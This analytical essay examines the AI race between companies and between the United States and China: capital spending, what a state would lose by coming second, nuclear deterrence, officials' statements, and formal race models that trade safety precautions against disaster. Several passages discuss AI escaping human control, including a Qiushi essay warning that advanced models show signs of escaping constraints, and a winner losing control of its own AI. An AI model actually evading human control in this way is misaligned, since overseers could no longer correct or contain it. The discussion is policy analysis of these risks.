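Of the companies whose main business seemed threatened, the one with cash, computing power and talent made an enormous effort to compete, while those without them cut staff, sold what they had or relied on a supplier that might replace them. This is roughly what the theory of resource limits predicts. But Chegg also tried to compete before it started to shrink, so the companies differed partly in how much effort they could make and whether it helped.

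Another possible, simpler explanation for the spending is that large companies saw a chance to make money. Pichai said Alphabet originally planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 because of customer demand and "the growing opportunities ahead of us", according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*. At the end of 2025, Google's cloud business, which rents computing power and AI to other companies, had $240 billion of unfulfilled orders. Its revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Chegg had no comparable new market, so it would have spent much less than Google even if neither company had been afraid.

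The timing gives some support to this explanation. If fear of ChatGPT were the main cause of the spending, the spending should have risen soon after December 2022. Alphabet's capital spending grew by only about 2 per cent in 2023, and Meta's fell. Data centres take time to build and AI chips were scarce, so part of the response may have been delayed. But Alphabet's largest increase came in 2026, when Google had caught up and OpenAI was the one alarmed. In July 2026, Pichai reported in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue had risen 82 per cent on strong demand for AI.

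Comparing companies with different amounts to lose also helps separate threat from opportunity as motives for spending. Amazon spent about $130 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than Alphabet, although chatbots hardly threatened its shops or warehouses. Some of that money went on warehouses, but much of it went on computing that Amazon could rent out, which suggests that opportunity was a motive. Apple's spending suggests that threat mattered too. Apple had ample cash, but chatbots seemed unlikely to replace the iPhone, and it spent less than $13 billion on capital projects in its 2025 financial year. In January 2026 it agreed to use Google's Gemini models for its assistant, Siri. However, Apple doesn't rent out computing power, so it also had less opportunity than Amazon or Google to earn money from data centres.

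Google's promotion of AI Mode is the strongest sign of fear at the company. A secure monopolist would have little reason to hurry customers from ordinary search to a product that earns less per query, but Google would have one if it expected those customers to leave for ChatGPT otherwise. Schindler's claim that most AI Mode queries are additional weakens this argument, and figures on how many replace ordinary searches would help test it. On present evidence, fear explains Google's haste in 2023 and its willingness to undercut its own search business better than it explains $200 billion of capital spending in 2026.

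Internal forecasts could show more directly whether a company is investing to pursue an opportunity or because it fears losing what it already has. Before approving a data centre, a company presumably estimates what it would earn with and without it. The motive is opportunity if most of the difference comes from new cloud customers, and fear if most of it comes from search revenue that would otherwise disappear.

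## How costly would losing the AI race be for a state?

A company that loses its main business may have to close, but a state that came second in AI would still have its territory, taxpayers and army on the day it lost. Its penalty would depend on what the winner could do next, and could range from slower growth to the end of the state's independence. The worst losses require the winner to have a larger lead or keep it longer.

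### Four kinds of loss

The mildest loss is economic. The winner's companies would be the first to sell AI that designs drugs or runs factories, and most of the profits would go to the winner's country. Much of this is a missed prize for the loser, since a country that grows by 3 per cent while its rival grows by 10 is still getting richer. The loser penalty arises when foreign AI destroys an industry the country already had, such as the programming and office work that India sells abroad. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the winner would struggle to keep its markets, because AI products gain little value from having many users and customers switch between them according to cost and convenience. A lead of a few months might therefore bring only a few months of extra sales.

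The second loss is dependence on a rival's AI. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries run on it, the rival could cut off the service, spy on users or build in faults. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, told the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that if China dominated the world's AI systems, it would embed models "with CCP [Chinese Communist Party] characteristics". Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, asked members of Congress to imagine a crisis over Taiwan in which compromised Chinese-made equipment works against American forces as they mobilise. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* warns more generally that countries that fall behind will be open to coercion.

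These warnings are about what could happen, and they apply more to a country in tenth place than to one in second. A close runner-up can use its own slightly worse models. A country without its own models might take years to build foreign AI into its institutions, but replacing it could take just as long, so the country could remain dependent on a foreign supplier even after that supplier loses its lead.

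The third loss is military inferiority, which the loser would suffer only if the winner's lead lasted longer than the loser took to field a response. For drones, the lead would probably have to last years, because better software is of little use without factories, parts and trained units. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that drones will dominate future wars and that Western countries depend on a drone industry dominated by China, so the country with the best models may not have the most drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, describes a Chinese system that could launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could not detect or counter. A lead of months might be enough for such attacks because they need no factories, though the advantage would shrink as the loser repaired its defences.

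The last and worst loss is sovereignty. The winner could decide who governs the loser and what its laws are, but would need a decisive strategic advantage to do so. Only this one of the four losses would give every losing state an existential stake, so most disagreement about how bad defeat would be is over whether a state could lose its sovereignty.

### The argument for a ruinous defeat

The argument that losing the AI race would be very costly for a state has four premises: AI speeds up AI research, a lead therefore compounds, a compounding lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and the winner uses that advantage against everyone else.

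Good evidence supports the first premise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says that a lead would put projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

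Research may not keep accelerating. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with shortages of chips, factories and electricity eventually limiting its pace. Research speed also grows more slowly than computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because each added researcher or experiment helps less than the last.

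The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability on some scale doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the laggard's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable, which might be enough to win a war.

### How quickly can a rival copy?

The main objection to the second premise is that laggards can copy leaders. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented distillation by three Chinese companies through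 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Governments could steal a model. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale whose top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers. The leading AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.

Copying helps a laggard less if progress is very fast. If a laggard is at most four months behind, the leader's AI is up to about 1.3 times as capable when capability doubles every year, but up to 16 times as capable when it doubles every month. Secrets might also become easier to keep. A reader who replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argued that once AIs do the research, no human researcher will know anything worth leaking. The reader thought that a head start of years would definitely let even a small country outgrow everyone else, and that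 months might, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Chips are much harder to copy than models. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice. The American advantage in computing power has the same basis. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, which he considers worth several years, and that its lead in research is a few months. If China stole the best American model, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies of it. If China then put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else.

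### Does the inventor gain the most?

A country that invents a technology may gain less from it than one that uses it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases this argument on earlier technologies that affected the whole economy. In the 1980s, for example, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip, but the United States trained far more software engineers and used computers in more of its economy. *The Real AI Race: America Needs More Than Innovation to Compete with China*, a 2025 article by Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, distinguishes five races between the United States and China, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues note in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

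Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar conclusion about war. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they think that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that AI advances are therefore unlikely to bring dominance quickly.

If AI spreads as slowly as past technologies did, a country that is second to invent it need not be second in growth or military power. But past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to use them. AI that can do an engineer's work could help install itself, and the country with the most computing power could run the most AI engineers. The history of past technologies is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to a world with superintelligence.

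### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The third premise has an economic version and a military one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the economic version, in which the leader comes to dominate without attacking anyone. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

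Suppose the leading country has 60 per cent of world output and initially grows at 6 per cent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 per cent and initially grows at 4 per cent. If each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, the leader's share reaches 69 per cent after ten years, 86 per cent after fifteen and 98 per cent after sixteen and a half. If both sides grew at the same steady rate, the leader's share would stay at 60 per cent.

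This works only if the leader starts with more than half of world output. Otherwise, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

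The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean stopping its own companies from selling it. Forethought expects these companies to earn the most by combining their AI with workers and factories abroad. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A group of allies might make that effort against their rivals, and export controls on chips are a first step towards it. A single country seems much less likely to make it against everyone else, including its friends.

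Even an enormous economic advantage does not guarantee control over another state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but have little ability to make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes. The main reason is that North Korea has nuclear weapons.

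### Nuclear retaliation as a floor

A state has a secure second strike if it can still destroy an attacker's cities after a nuclear attack. The winner of an AI race could remove this ability only by destroying all the loser's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the systems that transmit the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the loser launched.

AI could help with each of these. It could combine data from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors to look for submarines, recognise missile trucks in satellite images, break into command networks and tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the defender could usually respond more cheaply, for instance by playing recordings of submarines under water, covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. Missile defence is particularly expensive. The United States is discussing a system that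 might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Destroying the command network might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is wiped out.

A winner that tried to destroy the loser's nuclear weapons would need almost perfect success. Suppose the loser has 300 nuclear missiles and the winner has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. Three would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be only 5 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that none survived, the winner would need a chance of more than 99.96 per cent of destroying each missile. It could not rehearse the attack, so it could not be sure that its estimates were right.

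In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to let a state take much territory from a nuclear power, and that a country without AGI could resist coercion over its most vital interests. He notes that a state facing perfect missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into the winner's cities in advance.

Pimpale (2026) is less confident, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the loser could be vulnerable for a time if AI improved faster than the loser could adapt. The danger is greatest when the loser cannot see the improvement. It would notice a new network of missile interceptors or millions of sensors in the sea, which would take years to build, but it might never learn that its rival had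 become much better at analysing data the rival already collected. During parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised, though never well enough to find them all.

A lead in AI might also be useful even if the winner could not disarm the loser. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Many academics reply that no leader would willingly accept either loss. If the policy's supporters are right, the winner could take greater risks in a crisis than before.

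The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a state's independence better than its lesser interests. Under the earlier formula for nuclear crises, a state would accept any risk of war if losing its independence would be as bad as the war itself. In a trade dispute where it would gain 2 by winning, lose 2 by backing down and lose 90 in a nuclear war, it would accept a risk of at most about 4 per cent. A defeated nuclear power could therefore probably prevent conquest, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over lost markets or foreign control of its software.

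Nuclear deterrence protects states without nuclear weapons only if a nuclear-armed ally would risk its own cities to defend them. Those states could not be sure the ally would still do so once a rival had far better AI.

### Would the winner dominate?

A state with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a president might hesitate even if an AI system claimed to have found every Chinese weapon, because a mistake could cost American cities. They also mention Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology than its opponents and still failed to impose its will.

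These cases reassure the loser only up to a point. The United States had few bombs at first and could not have been sure of winning, whereas a decisive lead in AI would make attacking much safer. The winner would also have a reason to act before the loser caught up. Arbel and Tokson point out that the only lasting way to win is to conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. They use this to argue that nobody should want to win, but a losing government could see the same three outcomes as what it has to fear.

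The winner might also lose control of its own AI. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control yet expects it to remain an obedient tool of the Chinese state. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the rapid self-improvement that would produce a decisive lead would also make it more likely that no government controlled the resulting AI. That would be a disaster for the winner as well as the loser, so it would not count as a penalty for losing.

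### What the United States and China could lose

The United States would probably remain independent if it came second in the AI race. Two oceans separate it from any rival army, it has about 3,700 nuclear warheads, and its submarines can reach the open ocean directly. Anthropic warns that if China led, authoritarian governments would set the rules for AI and the best models would make large-scale automated repression possible. The most direct American losses would probably be in Asia, where the United States might no longer be able to defend Taiwan or reassure Japan. Some allies might then make their own arrangements with China.

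China is more exposed than the United States. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, and American forces are based in Japan and South Korea, while China has no forces based near the United States. American allies also produce much of the output that a rival bloc would need to outgrow China. Forethought thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up, but it would start from a smaller share than the United States and its allies. China's large drone factories, mobile missile launchers and strong record of copying AI models within months would limit the damage from losing.

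On balance, China seems to face a larger penalty than the United States for a given degree of defeat. China is also behind in computing power, so the penalty probably falls harder on the weaker competitor, which is necessary if it is to offset that competitor's cost disadvantage. China's supply of advanced chips may still limit how much it can increase its effort in response. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that Americans who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Chinese capabilities. The title refers to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960 that turned out not to exist.

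### Which losses could a deal remove?

Staying out of the race does not protect a country from these losses. Not every country faces all of them, though, and some of the losses are negotiable.

| Loss | Who would suffer it | What a deal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth and lost markets | Every non-winner misses the prize; some also lose existing industries | Share the gains through trade and access to the winner's AI |
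| Dependence | Mainly countries without good AI of their own | Guarantee supply or allow local control, but not remove the dependence |
| Military inferiority | Mainly the winner's rivals | Limit weapons that both sides can inspect |
| Loss of sovereignty | Potentially every non-winner | Prevent a decisive lead, if the deal comes early enough |

Timing matters most in the last row. Before either side has a decisive advantage, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement. Afterwards, the loser can no longer do this and has to rely on the winner's promise. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. That position would make sense if Chinese leaders thought they could lose their independence by coming second. If they expected only slower growth, a generous trade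 agreement might be enough to persuade them.

### How much weight does ruin deserve?

The evidence is stronger for the smaller losses than for the larger ones. AI speeds up AI research, rivals have repeatedly copied models within months, and the American lead in chips is large and likely to last longer than a lead in models. No country has yet had an AI lead that could show whether such a lead becomes decisive or what the winner would do with it. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that even an overwhelming advantage does not bring control over a nuclear-armed state, but military technology changed more slowly then than AI does now.

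An unlikely loss can still make up most of the stake. Suppose a government treats the first premise as settled and gives each of the other three a 50 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are, which makes the chance of subjugation 12.5 per cent. If the government puts the harm from subjugation at 1,000 and the harm from all the other losses at 50, subjugation adds 125 to its expected penalty, two and a half times as much as the other losses combined. If it thinks its nuclear weapons reduce the chance of the third premise from 50 to 10 per cent, subjugation adds only 25, half as much as the other losses. These numbers are invented, but two governments that agreed about everything except nuclear retaliation could reasonably disagree this much about how hard to race.

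## What do governments believe defeat in AI would mean?

How hard a government races depends on what it thinks it would lose, which may be very different from the actual loss. China would probably suffer more than the United States from coming second, but American officials have described defeat in more frightening terms than Chinese officials have.

### American statements

In July 2025 the Trump administration mostly described AI as a race worth winning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". It compared the AI race to the space race, which the United States could have lost and still been a superpower. In the foreword, President Donald Trump called American dominance "a national security imperative" but did not describe what a Chinese victory would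 do to Americans.

By 2026, US officials were talking about losing the AI race to China. On 23 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He went further on 8 September at an event run by Breitbart, a conservative news site, saying that if China won, "there is no day after tomorrow" and "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot" (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, 2026).

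Neither man explained how defeat would come about. *Bessent: If American AI Loses to China, Everything Else Is in Vain* (2026), from the Chinese-language site Huaqiao, reports that Bessent listed the $1.5 trillion defence budget and missile defences among the things that would become pointless. This suggests he meant military inferiority rather than lost markets. Trump's remark could refer to almost any kind of loss.

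Members of Congress disagree about whether losing to China is the main danger. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by regulating AI as Europe does. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would make little sense to someone who shared Bessent's view of defeat.

### Chinese statements

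Xi Jinping talks about AI mainly as an opportunity that China might miss. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he compared it to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run about 500 kilometres in a day, and said it should run fast and steadily. Xinhua's *The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance Through the Metaphor of the Swift Horse* (2026) also quotes him calling AI a rare historic opportunity and asking how people will get along with machines that have begun to think.

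China's official plans have a similar emphasis. A 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Neither plan gives a date for superintelligence.

The Chinese Communist Party's standard lesson from China's ruinous defeats by industrial powers after 1839 is that "the backward get beaten," and Xi has repeated it. He may therefore fear falling behind in AI more than his speeches about AI suggest.

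The most alarming Chinese statement is about losing control of AI rather than losing to a rival. On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the wording was probably deliberate.

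That would be a shared disaster, and it would be just as bad for China if a Chinese company caused it. Qing Yuan's complaints about foreign rivals are milder. The essay accuses unnamed countries of imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and says, citing World Bank figures, that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models. This fear of being shut out of a technology is closer to a fear of dependence than of conquest.

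*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may represent the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. It proposes starting with cooperation on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

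### Does China want superintelligence or better factories?

Many Western observers think the United States and China are running different races, as Rapley (2026) puts it in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*. In their view, American companies are trying to build superintelligence, while China's government wants AI in its factories, hospitals and offices. The AI Plus targets support this view, as does Xi's offer to developing countries of 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A government that expected one decisive invention would have little reason to set those targets or make that offer.

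Some Chinese scholars hold a similar view. After Trump ordered American agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, Jiang Yuhao objected that a new name would not make AI more useful. Jiang pointed out that heavy American spending had done little for productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

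Evidence also suggests that China wants AI for more than improving its factories. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean general-purpose AI that already exists. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is pursuing AGI by a different route, through AI that learns from the physical and social world. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are convinced that AGI is coming but not yet convinced that superintelligence is.

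Companies' beliefs are weak evidence of what the Politburo believes. On the public record, Chinese policy looks more like a push for wide industrial use of AI than a dash for superintelligence. In a contest over industrial use, second place is worth a lot and the penalty for losing builds up slowly, so China has good reason to keep going but little reason for a desperate effort. This could change quickly if Chinese leaders decided that superintelligence was near and would be decisive. They would then have much more at stake, even if the American lead stayed the same.

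### How Chinese military writers see American AI

Chinese military writers have watched American technology companies closely for at least a decade. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania describes how the Chinese military held high-level seminars on AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a leading Go player. The military was interested in AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, because a machine that could beat a champion at a strategy game might also help to command an army. Liu Guozhi, a general in charge of military science and technology, warned that those who did not disrupt would be disrupted.

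Some Chinese researchers have also treated American advances as something to copy. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a Meta model that anyone could download, into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the same year, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found Chinese defence experts worrying about their own forces' data, networks and sensors. These experts took falling behind seriously, but they treated it as a practical problem that China could work on.

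More recently, Anthropic's Mythos models, which have strong hacking abilities, have caused concern. A commentary published by China-US Focus says the "Mythos Moment" has unbalanced the global technological landscape, but it presents this as an opportunity for China to break Western monopolies. That does not suggest a country preparing to give up. However, this is a political commentary rather than military analysis, and what Chinese officers write in secret could be much more pessimistic.

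### Who were the statements for?

American officials have tended to describe defeat as a catastrophe when responding to calls to restrain AI. Bessent made his remark about the day after tomorrow when asked about local opposition to data centres. Huaqiao reports that Bessent gave technology companies a D-minus for their dealings with local communities, but also blamed some rural protests on Chinese agitation. On 13 September, a day after Amodei said the AI industry should slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should slow down or be regulated. Trump answered that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also rejected international supervision of AI in his speech to the United Nations (AFP, 2026, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international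 regulation of AI*).

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) draws the cynical conclusion that treating American primacy as a matter of national security lets the administration call any slowdown dangerous. Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026) connects Bessent's words with Xi's visit to Washington later that month. Both may be right, but an official who sincerely feared a Chinese victory would also say so when someone proposed slowing down. The timing shows that the claim was useful, but not whether Bessent and Trump believed it.

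Trump's tone had changed by November. In September he dismissed people who were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he was now saying that superintelligence "may be too super". He may have changed his mind because AI had advanced, and he may also have been talking to a different audience.

Chinese leaders have less need to frighten their public, because they can build data centres without persuading local residents. If they admitted that they feared an American victory, they would also look weak, and Washington would learn that its export controls were working. But they may be more worried than they appear. Stalin belittled the atomic bomb in public while hurrying to build one.

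### Money, chips and companies

Officials in Washington have not always put AI ahead of their other goals, as they presumably would if they really thought that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Guancha's *US Treasury Secretary: AI's Biggest Risk Is China Overtaking the United States* (2026) calls this a rare exemption from strict controls. Some officials argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but the sales are still an odd risk for a government that thinks losing would make everything else irrelevant.

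The American government is also divided. Zhou (2026) notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though the armed forces had reportedly used generative AI to choose targets in Iran. Zhou sees a deep conflict over who controls AI. Some American officials evidently care enough about controlling their own companies to risk slowing down one of the best.

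Public spending is a poor measure of how much the American government fears losing the AI race, because companies already pay for most of the data centres. Technology companies' capital spending of about $790 billion in 2026 is more than half the defence budget that Bessent mentioned. The government can therefore get an enormous effort without paying for it, whatever it believes about defeat.

China's government has put in more of its own money, but not as much as we would expect if it thought its survival were at stake. It set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in 2025. Both are meant to last for years, and Alphabet plans to spend almost four times their combined total in 2026 alone. Local governments and the military also spend money, some of it secretly, so the total must be higher.

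Chinese decisions about chips and models are more revealing. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably want every chip it could get, while one that worried about depending on America for decades might turn some down. China also lets its companies give away their best-known models. Zhou lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, which other companies can download and run. Giving models away is a good way to win users around the world, but a strange way to pursue a decisive strategic advantage unless better models are being kept back.

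### What each side will negotiate

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, and in November Bessent said it would cover how each side tests advanced models before release. It will also cover serious incidents, but ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it involves no commitment to slow AI development. After the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent added that both sides wanted to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short account of that meeting adds little detail.

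Exchanging testing methods barely weakens either side's position in the race, so it shows only that both worry somewhat about accidents. A concession that put one side at a serious disadvantage would reveal more. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for now, because the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty and China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. Fear of defeat could explain both refusals, but so could a desire to protect American companies' profits and the Chinese government's habitual secrecy.

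Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. A country that was behind and feared defeat would have reason to seek limits on the race, but so would one that only wanted cheaper chips and fewer export controls.

### If the leader has more to lose

The leader has plausible reasons to sound more frightened. The United States has allies, markets and a military position that it could lose to China, much as Britain had more to lose than Germany at sea. Loss aversion may add to the fear, because Americans are used to being first. The lead may also feel fragile. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, which is hard to reconcile with leading "by a lot".

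If American leaders really have the larger stake, contest theory predicts that the laggard will be more discouraged. In the earlier example, where both sides value the prize at 10 but effort costs the laggard twice as much, a penalty on the leader alone halved the laggard's chance of winning the all-pay auction. A leader might therefore exaggerate its fear of losing to discourage its rival. Suppose there is no penalty, but the laggard wrongly believes that the leader's stake is 20 instead of 10. The laggard then competes a quarter of the time instead of half. A leader that knows this can win three times out of four with almost no effort, which raises its expected payoff from 5 to about 7.5.

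But talk of catastrophe may also change what the laggard fears. A Chinese official who hears that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" learns both how much Washington cares about winning and what it expects to happen to the loser. If the official concludes that China faces the same penalty of 10 as the United States, the laggard's reach in the example rises from five units to ten. Its average effort rises from about 0.6 units to 2.5, and the leader's from 2.5 to 5.

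## How do models weigh losing the AI race against a catastrophe for everyone?

Unlike an ordinary contest, which ends in victory or defeat, an AI race can also end in disaster for everyone if somebody's AI escapes control. Rushing to avoid defeat makes this disaster more likely, so a competitor has to decide how bad losing would be compared with the disaster. Formal models of AI races assign a value to each outcome, and their conclusions often depend on the value they assign to losing.

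### Enmity and precautions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI first, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI first, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 values it no more than a disaster.

Each team chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's speed is its capability minus its precautions. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows either team's capability, and all capabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If one team cuts its precautions by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance of winning raises its expected payoff by s × e points.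 But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now a point less likely to be safe, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. The gain and loss are equal when s × e is one half.

With an enmity of 1, both teams therefore set precautions at 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, they take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to losing, but they leave enmities above 1 out of their model. The same formula still works for those values. At an enmity of 2, precautions fall to 0.25 and three-quarters of races end in disaster.

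Raising enmity above 1 has less effect if the teams can see each other's capabilities. A team with a lead of 0.4 can then take precautions of 0.8 at an enmity of 0.5, and 0.4 at an enmity of 1 or 2. At an enmity of 2, the second team would rather make disaster certain than let the leader win, but it has no precautions left to drop and still can't overtake.

A lead can discourage a laggard only if the laggard knows it is behind, but in this model that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The average lead between two teams is one third, so at an enmity of 1 the leader's precautions also average one third. Two-thirds of races end in disaster, compared with half when nobody knows who is ahead.

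### When does racing beat caution?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a cautious programme and an accelerated one. One or the other always gets AGI first. The first receives A and the second receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a disaster.

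Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), so the country benefits if this exceeds c. If the rival is already accelerating, the country always benefits from accelerating too, because it incurs c whatever it does.

Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, because the second country can still use the AGI that the first one built. The table sets A to 100, x to 0.3 and c to 20, and compares a B of 40 with a B of −100, which represents a loser penalty.

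| Choices | Payoffs if B is 40 | Payoffs if B is −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 0 each |
| One accelerates | 62 for that country, 38 for the other | 20 for that country, −60 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | −20 each |

When B is 40, a country is worse off if it accelerates first, so two cautious countries can stay cautious if they trust each other. When B is −100, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up worse off than if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and with these numbers, any penalty for losing produces one.

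As in other contests, only the gap between winning and losing affects the choice, so it does no harm to assume that B is positive if A is large enough to make up for it.

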